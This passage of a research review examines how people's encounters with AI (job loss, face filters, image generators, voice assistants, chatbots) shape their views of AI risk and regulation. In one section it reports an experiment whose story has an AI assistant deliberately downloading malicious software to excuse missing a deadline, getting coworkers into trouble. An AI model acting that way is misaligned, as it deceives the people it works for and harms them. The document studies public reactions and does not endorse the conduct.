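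Workers outside the arts may want the same kind of control once they see the issue. In an experiment with 1,039 employed Americans, *Labor as Capital* showed some a video of AI models doing office tasks, which explained that companies can train such models on workplace data. These workers strongly supported owning the data their work produces.

Some of this concern extends to broader AI policy. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who wins and who loses from AI. Respondents who saw AI as a threat to workers and consumers tended to prefer policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. A law that delayed job losses across the economy would affect far more than one trade, but it would still address AI's effects on work.

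It is unknown whether losing work to AI makes people more afraid of a catastrophe, because none of these studies of threatened workers measured that fear. An illustrator who has watched a program learn her style in two years might well conclude that AI could soon do almost anything, and find warnings about losing control of it more believable. She might also resent such warnings if she thinks they distract from the companies that copied her work. There is no evidence on which reaction is more common.

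### Lost work or prior opinion?

A translator who has lost clients may want AI regulated because she already disliked it, rather than because of the loss. The available surveys suggest that prior opinion matters more than many people would expect. In the Economic Innovation Group's analysis, workers' existing beliefs predicted their anxiety about AI much better than their industry, income, age or party did. This is a little circular, since pessimism about technology is close to anxiety about AI. But if exposure to competition were the main cause, workers' industries should have mattered more.

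Gallego and colleagues measured both the tasks in people's jobs and their worries about technology, so they could separate the two more cleanly. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for slowing technology was about 0.10 higher among people with the most automatable tasks than among those with the least. When the researchers controlled for worry, that gap shrank to about 0.05 and could have been due to chance. The gap in support between the most and the least worried people was nearly 0.3. Worried people's jobs were only slightly easier to automate than other people's, so most of the worry must have come from something else.

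Research on artists offers a similar hint. Meng and colleagues report that Sikorski and colleagues surveyed people in game development and found students among the most negative about AI. Students can't have lost many jobs to AI yet, but fear of losing their future careers could still explain their answers.

People also stand to lose more than money. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. About a quarter valued their jobs mainly for the pay, while the rest cared more about purpose, company or status. Among workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, those who cared about more than pay showed the sharpest increases in political pessimism and in the belief that the system is rigged. This could help explain why threatened workers so often prefer slowing technology to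 compensation, since a benefit payment doesn't replace the other things they value in their work. But this is a single survey, and people who already think the system is rigged may be more likely to expect harm from AI.

Almost all of this evidence concerns people who feel threatened rather than people who have lost work, and the two groups could differ. Displaced workers may not blame technology. In one American survey experiment, people who said robots or foreign competition had displaced them were more likely than others to support nationalist policies, but the difference vanished among participants who learned what had caused the job losses. A translator whose agency stops calling may never find out whether it switched to AI, found someone cheaper or lost its own clients, and if she doesn't know AI was involved, the loss can hardly shape her view of it.

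To separate the effect of losing work from the opinions people already held, researchers would have to measure people's views before AI entered their trade and then compare those who lost work with similar people who didn't. They can no longer do this for illustrators and translators, except with surveys that happened to include them before 2022. They could still do it for occupations such as accounting and law, where AI has arrived but most people still have their jobs.

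## Image filters, image generators and voice assistants

Image generators took work from some illustrators, but most people have encountered them as toys, as they did the earlier face filters. Such toys could affect their users' view of AI in two opposite ways. They may make AI seem trivial, so that someone who knows it from adding dog ears to a selfie doesn't take talk of its dangers seriously. Or they may teach people about those dangers early. A person who has used a phone app to age a friend's face knows how easily a photograph can mislead, and may start to wonder where the photo went and whose art the software was trained on.

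A toy could make people more careful about privacy and also make catastrophe seem far-fetched. Both effects would depend on people connecting the toy with AI, though Pew found that only 7% of Americans think first of images and videos when they hear the term.

### Three crazes

In July 2019, celebrities began posting pictures of themselves made to look old by FaceApp, an app from a company in St Petersburg, Russia. About 80 million people had downloaded it, according to Good Morning America's *Senate calls on FBI, FTC to investigate privacy risks of FaceApp* (2019). Chuck Schumer, who led the Democrats in the US Senate, asked the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. He warned in his letter that the app required "full and irrevocable access" to users' photos and data, according to The Moscow Times (2019).

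Some of the alarm was mistaken. Snopes' *If You Used FaceApp, Do Russians Now Own All of Your Photographs?* (2019) traced one widely shared claim, that the app was uploading all of a user's images, to a software developer's mistake. But FaceApp did upload the photos that people chose to edit, and it began to warn them more clearly after the criticism, according to Morris's *FaceApp Reacts to Privacy Concerns, Warns Users When It Uploads a Photo* (2019). Users could learn from this that an app may send their face to a company's computers, but that lesson is more about data than about AI, since any app that stores photos raises the same worry.

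Lensa, a photo app from Prisma Labs, added "magic avatars" in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. For a small fee, it turned people's selfies into 50 to 200 portraits of them as rock stars, astronauts or fairy princesses. Euronews (2022) reported over 5 million downloads by mid-December, while Miltner (2024) gives 13.5 million installations after the launch.

Artists complained that Lensa's portraits depended on stolen art. Some pointed to what looked like the mangled remains of a signature in the corner of a portrait, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Is Popular A.I. Photo App Lensa Stealing From Artists?*. A generator trained on many signed paintings tends to put a scrawl in the corner because paintings often have one, and the scrawl usually isn't any particular person's name. Still, it gave users who noticed it a good hint that the software had learned from human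 artists.

The largest of the three crazes came in late March 2025, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator. People used it to redraw their photos in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that made *Spirited Away*. In about a week, more than 130 million people made over 700 million images, according to OpenAI figures in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT gained a million users in a single hour on 31 March. The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's weekly users passed 150 million for the first time that year, according to Reuters' *Ghibli-style AI art frenzy pushes ChatGPT to record user surge* (2025).

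Studio Ghibli co-founder Hayao Miyazaki once said he was "utterly disgusted" by AI animation (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025, *Inside the history of ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images*). Anyone who followed the news about the trend for Ghibli-style images could therefore learn that software can imitate a famous artist's style on request and that the artist might hate it.

A survey would probably count people who joined ChatGPT that Monday as having started with a chatbot, though many of them wanted a picture filter.

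### Did playing with pictures make AI seem harmless?

*Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a small 2022 survey that is the nearest thing to a test of the triviality claim. Thirty-five visitors to a public science event at a Finnish university accepted an invitation to answer questions online. Twelve had tried an image generator, most often DALL-E Mini, a free tool known for crude and funny pictures. Those twelve rated image generation as less important for their own professional future than the other 23 did. One participant, aged 37, called the systems "great fun and humorous" and couldn't think of any way they might be personally dangerous.

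This is weak support for the claim. Oppenlaender and colleagues put the difference at about half a standard deviation and report it as statistically significant, but a difference of that size between groups of 12 and 23 normally wouldn't be significant. Expecting not to need image generators at work is also different from thinking that AI is harmless. Many participants who saw no danger to themselves still warned that the technology would spread fake news, copy artists' work or take their jobs.

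A much larger survey suggests that Americans already had similar worries. For *Artists or art thieves?* (2024), Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues questioned 1,035 people between 8 and 18 December 2022, while Lensa was in the news. About 47% agreed that image generators will steal artists' styles and 51% that they will take artists' jobs, while 21% disagreed with each. Yet more people supported developing the generators (36%) than opposed it (20%).

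Support for AI art had almost no correlation with worries about theft and lost jobs (−0.05). This fits poorly with both the triviality claim and the affect heuristic, which implies that people who like a technology see less risk in it.

But these worries may not have come from using image generators. In the survey, people who closely followed technology news were both more supportive of AI art and more worried about it. Brewer and colleagues also showed some participants a single tweet. A tweet in which an artist expressed concern lowered support for AI art by 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and a tweet that called AI images real art raised it by 0.23. Neither tweet clearly changed beliefs about theft and jobs.

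Both surveys are now history, since the image generators of 2022 often botched hands and lettering.

### Opinions before and after AI images

More recent studies have measured people's opinions when they encounter AI images, mostly by showing them pictures rather than letting them make any. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, randomly divided 470 Americans into three groups. One group saw a picture they were told was by AI, one saw a picture from the same set with a fictional human artist's name, and one saw no picture. The researchers then asked whether AI threatens people's jobs and well-being.

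The three groups averaged 4.59, 4.50 and 4.55 on a seven-point scale, so seeing AI art made no detectable difference. Their views of AI as a threat to human identity were just as similar. People who liked the AI-labelled picture more tended to see AI as less of a threat to jobs and well-being, but they may have liked it more because they were already relaxed about AI. The question isn't settled, because Malecki and colleagues also cite experiments by Gabbiadini and colleagues in which music and artworks credited to AI made AI seem more of a threat to human identity.

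Seeing many images at once seems to have a larger effect. In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) had the image generator Stable Diffusion XL draw people in 40 roles, such as doctor, refugee and felon, then blended the faces for each role into one portrait. A face-analysis program classified only six of the 40 portraits as women, and the portraits of criminals were generally darker-skinned than those of white-collar workers. The researchers then showed 291 Americans either the portraits or a table of the same biases, which most people looked at for about a minute.

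The table gives average agreement on a five-point scale before and after.

| Statement | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I trust what AI produces | 3.64 | 3.13 |
| AI treats groups equally | 3.39 | 2.64 |
| AI has a positive impact on society | 3.48 | 3.30 |
| Developers build AI responsibly | 3.25 | 3.14 |

The change in the last row could be due to chance, but the others are larger than chance would easily produce. Seeing biases in one image generator seems to have affected participants' views of AI in general. However, every participant saw the biases, so there was no comparison group, and some may have guessed which answers the researchers expected. Support for making AI companies audit their systems averaged 4.12 out of 5, but Ding and colleagues asked about it only afterwards, so the portraits may not have changed it.

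Ordinary users are also unlikely to learn the same thing by playing with an image generator. Someone who asks for a picture of a doctor gets one doctor, and one male doctor is no evidence of bias. The pattern appears only across many images, which the researchers had collected.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Meets Assessment* (Karakaya Özyer and Aydın, 2026) reports an experiment in which three classes of trainee teachers in Turkey used different AI tools to design assessment tasks. One class used only ChatGPT, one used ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, and one used ChatGPT and a video-making tool. On a 12-to-60 scale of positive attitudes to AI, the ChatGPT-only class rose from 42.2 to 45.9, the image generator class rose from 43.9 to 48.1, and the video class fell from 45.3 to 44.5.

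Adding an image generator therefore increased the gain by only about half a point, and the three classes' final scores did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that the form of AI makes little difference. Karakaya Özyer and Aydın assigned whole classes rather than individual students, so other differences between the classes could have hidden or created an effect. They also had usable results from only 94 of the 139 students who started, and no class used an image generator without ChatGPT.

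Artists distinguish much more sharply between chatbots and image generators. In *ORIBA* (2025), a study of a role-play chatbot for artists who invent characters, participants rated AI dialogue systems 4.07 on average and image generation 3.07. They also disagreed much more about image generation. One was neutral about chatbots but said she wouldn't change her negative view of AI images until the issue of authorship was resolved. The form of AI clearly matters to people whose own craft is at stake, but these ratings cover their views of the tools, not of AI's wider dangers.

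In the interview study *Text as a Tool*, Jerrentrup (2025) asked German students whether AI is good or bad for humanity before they tried Midjourney. They had used ChatGPT but were new to image generation. The students were excited at first, and some grew frustrated when they couldn't get the picture they had in mind. The design was close to right for studying a first encounter with image generators, but with only twelve students and no comparison group, the study can't show whether using Midjourney changed their view of AI's effect on humanity.

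No study appears to have measured support for regulation or worry about catastrophe both before and after people used an image filter or generator, so the triviality claim and its opposite are both untested for those two attitudes.

### What people think a voice assistant is

Unlike filters, voice assistants have names and answer questions, so people may form ideas about what kind of thing they are dealing with. In 2023 Teresa Flanagan, Gavin Wong and Tamar Kushnir published a study in which they asked 127 American children aged 4 to 11 about Alexa, a robot vacuum cleaner and a humanoid robot. The children credited each with some features of a living agent, such as the ability to think, but older children did so less.

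Adults don't always see voice assistants consistently either. Alisha Pradhan, Leah Findlater and Amanda Lazar put Amazon smart speakers in older people's homes and reported in 2019 that the same person could treat the speaker as a companion at one moment and as a device for getting information at another. Loneliness seemed to make people more likely to treat it as a companion.

Both studies predate the chatbots now built into many assistants, and neither was about the risks of AI. A child who thinks Alexa has a mind might later find it easier to believe that AI could have goals of its own, or might think of AI as friendly. Testing this would require asking the same children again years later.

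*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested only whether pictures of voice assistants make people more favourable to AI in general. In March 2020, 1,936 US adults read a short definition of AI. Some participants, chosen at random, also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", and the rest read both messages or neither.

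The researchers also randomly varied the pictures. Participants saw either Amazon's Echo Dot speaker and the Siri logo, two friendly-looking robots, menacing AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or no picture. They then said how much they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where higher scores meant more support for AI.

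The pictures had no detectable effect on their own. The text had a small effect, with average support of 2.59 after the hopeful message and 2.41 after the frightening one. But the two interacted. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful message and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film villains with the frightening one.

A picture of a familiar speaker didn't reassure people by itself, but it may have made a hopeful message more convincing. Similarly, Margalit and Raviv found that a few comments about AI changed workers' political views more than having an algorithm as a manager did. In both experiments, people seem to have needed words to connect an example of AI with a view about what society should do.

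The experiment is also dated, as it comes from a time when Siri and Alexa were probably the best-known AI products. Glancing at a picture of a speaker is very different from living with one for years, and most participants must have known about voice assistants already. Bingaman and colleagues asked about a ban, an extreme form of regulation, but not about milder rules. Some participants read a message that mentioned the threat to humanity, but the researchers didn't ask anyone how worried they were about it.

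### How much evidence there is for each form

The table compares the closest evidence for each form of AI.

| Form | Closest evidence | Support for regulation | Worry about catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face filters | Download counts and news reports | Not measured | Not measured |
| Image generators | Three classes using different tools, and experiments with pictures | Audits only, after viewing | Not measured |
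| Voice assistants | Studies of what people think the device is, and one experiment with pictures | A ban only, after viewing | Not measured |
| Chatbots | Randomized experiments in which people used one | Measured after use | Measured after use, with a vague question |
| Workplace software | A randomized experiment with an algorithmic manager | Only support for government use of AI | Not measured |

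The evidence is by far the best for chatbots, though even that comes mostly from single sessions. Researchers have hardly tested filters and smart speakers, so we can't conclude that only chatbots change people's views of AI risk. This gap especially limits comparisons between generations, because many people now in their twenties probably met filters and speakers first.

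## Whether one form of AI comes to stand for all AI

The first form of AI someone meets can shape their views of AI in general only if they generalize from it. A person can use a smart speaker for years and form a firm opinion of it without that opinion affecting their views on AI regulation. People might generalize because the first form is what they picture when they hear "AI", or because they assume other AI systems behave the same way. Researchers have studied both possibilities, but without knowing which form of AI their participants met first.

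### What people picture

In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults to name the "first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". The table compares some of their answers with the share of adults in the same survey who use or own something similar.

| Type of AI | Named it first | Use or own something similar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots | 29% | 49% use a chatbot |
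| Robots and science fiction | 8% | 13% have a vacuum cleaner that uses AI |
| Images and videos | 7% | 24% make or edit them with a chatbot |
| Search engines | 3% | 60% read AI summaries of search results |
| Virtual assistants | 2% | 35% have a smart speaker |

Another 6% named generative AI or large language models, the software behind chatbots. Even if all of them meant chatbots, only about 35% of Americans think of a chatbot first, so no single form stands for AI in most people's minds. In Pew's published list of questions, this one comes before any mention of chatbots, so the survey probably didn't prompt the answer.

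The first form of AI that comes to mind is often not the first one a person met. Many Americans probably met a voice assistant first, but only 2% named one. The answers grouped under robots can't all come from experience either, since they included films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). People seem to picture what they use now, what the news covers or what they have seen in films.

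The form of AI people think of first varies somewhat with age. In August 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US adults which of ten options came to mind first when they thought of AI. Robotic automation was the most common choice at 20%, followed by text-generation tools at 13% and customer support chatbots at 10%. People aged 45 and over were most likely to choose robotics, while younger adults were more likely to choose text tools. These figures can't be compared directly with Pew's, because YouGov's respondents chose from a list and Pew's answered in their own words.

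The age difference could mean that people keep the picture of AI they grew up with, as the idea of technology generations suggests, or it could reflect what people were using at the time. Only 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023, according to Pew Research Center, and chatbot use is much more common among the young. Asking the same people again, now that more of them use chatbots, would help separate the two explanations. If the older group still pictured robots, that would suggest the early picture lasts.

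People also can't generalize from a product to AI unless they think of the product as AI. In a second YouGov poll that month, 76% said that a chatbot answering customers' questions was an example of AI and 69% said the same of a self-driving car, but only 46% said so of a fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep.

### From computer to friend

People's picture of AI can include more than a product. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like ... because ...". They recruited about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 and collected 11,790 usable metaphors. A program grouped metaphors with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 types.

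People most often compared AI to a tool or a brain (10% each), followed by a search engine (9%) and an assistant or a robot (8% each). Others compared it to a child, a genie or a god. Fifty-seven people, about 0.5%, called it a thief.

Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score each metaphor. To measure human-likeness, they had a model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so calling AI a teacher counts as human-like. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. The average warmth of all the metaphors rose by 41%, while their average competence fell by 8%. People increasingly described AI as a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often as a computer or search engine.

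The surveys used a new sample each time, so they can't show which individuals changed. But every participant had to give a metaphor, and the American population hardly changes in 15 months. Unless the people signing up for the surveys had changed in some unmeasured way, many Americans must have replaced one picture of AI with another. That counts against first pictures being permanent. The fall in perceived competence also fits the experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, in which talking to a chatbot made people more critical of its abilities.

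Age, gender, ethnicity, the month of the survey and use of AI tools together explained 12% of the variation in people's trust in AI. Adding the type of metaphor raised this to 15%, and adding scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. Adding all of these measures raised the figure for willingness to adopt AI from 10% to 18%. Cheng and colleagues describe this as strong prediction, which seems generous when about four-fifths of the variation remains unexplained.

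The direction of causation is also unclear. A person who already distrusts AI may call it a thief for that reason. Cheng and colleagues mention research on crime in which metaphors seemed to influence policy views. People who thought of crime as a virus were more inclined to support rehabilitation than people who thought of it as a beast. Metaphors for AI could have a similar effect, but Cheng and colleagues' survey can't show whether they do, and they asked about trust and adoption, not regulation or catastrophe.

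### When one AI does wrong

Experiments provide better evidence on whether people generalize from one AI to others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) had 720 Americans read about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, and its coworkers got into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Some participants read that the assistant was a chatbot and others that it was a person.

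Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do wrong things, such as breaking the law. They also rated chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. A second experiment with 684 people used the same story but named the assistant Ezal, which pilot participants had found neither very human nor very machine-like. Its general questions were about all AIs and all humans.

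The table shows how much higher the ratings were after the sabotage story than after the ordinary one. The last column is the rise for the group divided by the rise for the individual, calculated here from the averages Manoli and colleagues report.

| Who did wrong | Rise for the individual | Group | Rise for the group | Share that spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot assistant | 1.90 | Chatbot assistants | 1.19 | 63% |
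| A human assistant | 2.63 | Human assistants | 0.82 | 31% |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.79 | All AIs | 1.10 | 39% |
| Ezal, a human | 2.88 | All humans | 0.10 | 3% |

People thought noticeably worse of all AIs after reading about one AI's sabotage, but reading about one human's sabotage barely changed their view of humanity. Views of both chatbot assistants and AIs in general worsened by between 0.8 and 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect for reading a short story. In the first experiment, the difference between chatbot assistants and human assistants could have been due to chance. In the second, the difference between AIs and humans was clear and accounted for about 4% of the variation that other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.04).

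However, "double standard" is a slightly misleading name for this. Even after reading about the sabotage, people rated AIs in general at 3.61 and humans in general at 4.15, so they still expected more wrongdoing from humans. One bad colleague taught them less about humans because everyone has already met thousands of people, some of them awful.

The averaging model gives the same result. A terrible encounter, scored as −1, lowers a person's opinion from 0 to −0.33 if they have had one neutral encounter before, but only to about −0.01 if they have had a hundred. If this is why people generalize from one AI, they should do so less as they get to know more AIs. Manoli and colleagues also suggest that people have too little experience with AI to have settled moral views of it, though the researchers put more weight on the tendency to see outsiders as all alike.

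Their experiments have other limits. Participants read about a single fictional workplace, and the researchers didn't question them again later. The assistant did nothing admirable in any version, so the experiments can't show whether good behaviour affects people's views of other AI as much as bad behaviour does.

### When one algorithm makes a mistake

People can hold an AI's failures against other systems even when it has done nothing immoral. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on mistakes in public services. In one, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care fell from 56 to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would be to get such calculations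 wrong.

The second algorithm averaged 5.32 on a seven-point scale and the second person averaged 4.84, a gap of 0.36 standard deviations. In most of the experiments, the gap was between about 0.3 and 0.65. It was almost the same in a nationally representative sample (0.35) as among people who worked or had trained in technology (0.34).

Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as much more alike than humans are. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 and of people at 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected mistakes. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which had very little in common. The gap between algorithms and people then fell from 0.89 points to 0.19, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The gap also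 disappeared when participants read that a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help.

This is good evidence that beliefs about similarity matter, but the size of the effect is less certain. Every participant read about a failure, so the experiments did not measure what people would have expected of the second algorithm otherwise. Some of the gap could come from a distrust of algorithms that participants already had. Longoni and colleagues tried to deal with this by telling participants how often such calculations are wrong, and the gap also disappeared when algorithms seemed varied, which counts against a general distrust. Still, telling people that two systems have almost nothing in common comes close to telling them not to generalize. The experiments by Manoli and colleagues include the missing comparison, because some participants read about an assistant that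 did nothing wrong.

People who scored well on a 16-question test of AI and algorithms generalized from the failure about as much as people who scored badly. This is some evidence against the idea that the effect will fade with experience, although Longoni and colleagues point out that the test didn't cover everyday knowledge of products such as Siri and Alexa. Using many AI systems may teach people that the systems differ, even though textbook knowledge doesn't.

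Parents and expectant parents who had read about an algorithm's failure also said they were less inclined to apply for family benefits in their own state if an algorithm handled them there, by 0.55 standard deviations. The hot stove effect could therefore extend to products other than the one that caused it.

### People can tell AI systems apart

People don't think all AI is the same, since they rate a robot vacuum cleaner and a self-driving car differently. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans about 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant and a corporation. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of the 26, and rated each one's mind and moral standing from 0 to 100.

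The ratings of moral agency combined how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how much blame it would deserve. They ranged from 23 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 55 for a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software. The Tesla's rating was level with a chimpanzee's, and ChatGPT's was about level with a cat's. Ratings of the ability to plan and show self-control ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy.

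People made fewer distinctions between AIs in the same category. Ratings of planning and self-control did not differ significantly between ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika and the mental health chatbot Wysa. But participants held Replika and Wysa more morally responsible than ChatGPT, perhaps because the descriptions presented both as sources of emotional support.

This is consistent with the spillover experiments, because people may know that two AI systems differ and still be wary of both after a bad experience with one. The questions also differed. Ladak and colleagues showed people a varied set of systems one after another, which encourages comparison, while Manoli and colleagues asked about "AIs, in general", which encourages people to lump them together. None of these experiments combined the two designs. Researchers could do so by telling people about a chatbot's sabotage and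 then asking them to rate Alexa, a Roomba and a self-driving car, to find out how far a bad impression spreads.

Opinion polls also suggest that people view AI in general differently from particular uses of it. In 2023 polling, YouGov found that Americans were slightly more positive about the future effects of specific types of AI than about those of AI as a whole. A majority expected translation tools to do more good than harm, while self-driving vehicles, customer support chatbots and facial recognition got the worst ratings. People who happily use a translation app can therefore still be pessimistic about "AI", a term that may make them think of something else.

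### Which experiences spread

These findings suggest that people generalize more from bad acts than from pleasant use, and more to similar systems than to distant ones. The table tests this rule against the spillover experiments and four other experiments from earlier sections.

| What people read about or used | What researchers then asked about | What the rule predicts | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
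| Story of an AI assistant's sabotage | AIs in general | Some spread | Expected wrongdoing rose a lot |
| News story about an algorithm's mistake | An algorithm with the same job elsewhere | Strong spread | It spread more than a person's mistake |
| Biased portraits from an image generator | Trust in what AI produces | Some spread | Trust fell |
| An algorithm as manager | AI in public policy | Some spread | No clear change |
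| A short, pleasant chat with a chatbot | Medical AI and more abstract uses | Little spread, mostly to medical AI | Less fear of medical AI only |
| Half an hour of work with ChatGPT | AI as a threat to humanity | Almost no spread | Agreement fell by ten points |

The rule fits four cases well and two badly. Its part about similarity is better supported. In experiments by Manoli and colleagues, 63% of the damage to one chatbot assistant's reputation spread to other chatbot assistants, but only 39% of the damage to Ezal's spread to AIs in general. The comparison is rough because the two experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether they used a name. The result from Schmidt and colleagues, measured after pleasant use, fits the same pattern.

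The half hour with ChatGPT is the clearest exception, because it was pleasant and it affected answers about humanity's future. But the ten-point fall was only about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with more than 0.8 for the story of sabotage, so the effect of the bad act was still roughly four times as large. The sabotage was also a far more extreme event. A fair comparison would need an equally impressive good deed, such as an AI assistant saving its coworkers' project the night before the deadline.

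The algorithmic manager is harder to explain, because the workers who lost the better-paid task had a bad experience that didn't affect their views of other AI. One possible reason is that losing the task was a small disappointment, not wrongdoing. Another is that people read about or looked at the three bad examples that did affect their views of other AI, and the fault in each was obvious. The workers had to decide for themselves whether the algorithm had treated them badly and whether that was relevant to AI used in parole or policing.

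This second explanation fits what happened with nanotechnology, where people saw the whole field as slightly more or less risky depending on which use a short news story emphasized. If it is right, how much people generalize depends more on whether they read about an AI or used it themselves than on whether it behaved well or badly. Vignette experiments would then overstate how much people generalize from products they use. An experiment could test this by having some people deal with a chatbot that cheats them out of a small bonus while others only read about it.

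The similarity part of the rule implies that meeting a voice assistant first should influence people's views of chatbots more than meeting a face filter first, because voice assistants, like chatbots, answer questions in words. The rule is harder to apply to workplace software. A hiring program that unfairly rejects someone has done something bad, but the person may see little resemblance between that program and the chatbot on their phone.

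### From one AI to threat and regulation

People can expect AIs to misbehave or make mistakes without fearing a catastrophe or wanting new laws. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring those fears and policy views in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, they described an individual AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. They then asked about AI in general, including how threatening it seemed and which policies participants supported.

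Describing one AI as autonomous made AI in general seem more threatening. Describing it as sentient had a weaker and less consistent effect on perceived threat, but did more to make people think that AIs deserve moral concern. The autonomy description had no effect on policy preferences, and the sentience description had inconsistent effects.

A single example can make people feel more threatened by AI without making them want more regulation. This may be because most Americans already support rules for AI, which leaves less room for an example to increase that support.

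The result also suggests that the usual labels for forms of AI may hide autonomy, the feature that matters most for fear. The label "chatbot" covers both a system that only answers questions and a much more autonomous one that books flights, sends emails and runs programs by itself. If real use affects people the way descriptions do, people whose first AI acted on its own should find AI more threatening than people whose first AI waited for each instruction. Few Americans seem to picture AI that way yet, as under 0.5% in Pew Research Center's survey named AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, as the first type of AI that came to mind.

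## What surveys and panels show over time

The spillover experiments measured opinions minutes after people read a short description. Surveys cover years of ordinary encounters with AI, though they are much better at showing how opinion has changed than why it has changed.

### What users and non-users disagree about

People who use AI like it more than people who don't, but they worry about it almost as much. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024, drawn from an online pool and matched to the census. They compared people who had used a writing tool such as ChatGPT with people who hadn't, allowing for differences in gender, education, income and several beliefs about science. On seven-point scales, users' support for developing AI was 0.86 points higher, and they rated its benefits relative to its risks 0.65 points higher.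 But their average concern about eight specific outcomes, which included faked election photos and AI scam calls but not human extinction, was only 0.26 points lower.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of June and July 2026, the gap between users and non-users depended heavily on the area they were asked about. The table shows how many people expected AI to have a negative effect on each area over the next ten years.

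| Area | Non-users | Heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education and skills | 49% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 55% |
| Accuracy of online news | 57% | 49% |
| Jobs | 58% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% |

Non-users were more often unsure, which hides part of the difference. Among people who gave an opinion on jobs, the gap was about 7 points. Still, the pattern makes sense, because heavy users can judge from experience whether a chatbot helps them learn, but they can't tell from a helpful answer where their data went.

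Heavy users of AI worry more than other people on some subjects. Gallup (2025) compared Americans who had used five or six AI-enabled products in the past week with those who had used fewer. The heavy users were more positive about AI's effect on medical diagnosis and treatment but more negative about its effect on misinformation, which 75% of them expected AI to make worse.

Support for regulation may have little to do with how much people like AI. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 students who were finishing a graduate AI course in April and May 2021. Most of the students already worked in computing. On five-point scales, the students scored 1.17 points higher than the public on support for using AI and 1.04 points higher on expecting to benefit from it personally,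 but the two groups' support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points.

In the public sample, people who expected AI to benefit them or society were more supportive of using it, but this expectation did not predict their views on governing it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe perceived benefit as driving attitudes to use, but they questioned each person only once, and their statistical model assumed that perceived benefit influences support rather than the reverse. They acknowledge that models with other assumptions could fit the same data.

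This result seems to conflict with the affect heuristic, which implies that people who like AI should see less need to control it. It also seems to conflict with the British experiment in which half an hour with ChatGPT reduced support for limits on AI. Perhaps a good session changes people's answers briefly, while their settled views on regulation depend more on values. In the 2021 survey, individualism, egalitarianism and scepticism about technology all strongly predicted attitudes to AI.

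Extreme fears about AI are less common than polls on concern suggest. Guingrich and Graziano found in *P(doom) versus AI optimism* that most of the Americans they surveyed disagreed with beliefs such as that AI will take over the world. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned about human survival, but people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. The share is lower when pollsters ask about likelihood. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

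### Why these gaps don't measure the effect of use

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact if they were more familiar with technology, more agreeable, less neurotic or less lonely. Personality changes slowly in adulthood, so most of these differences must predate ChatGPT. If they also influence who tries chatbots, part of the gap in views between users and non-users is a selection effect.

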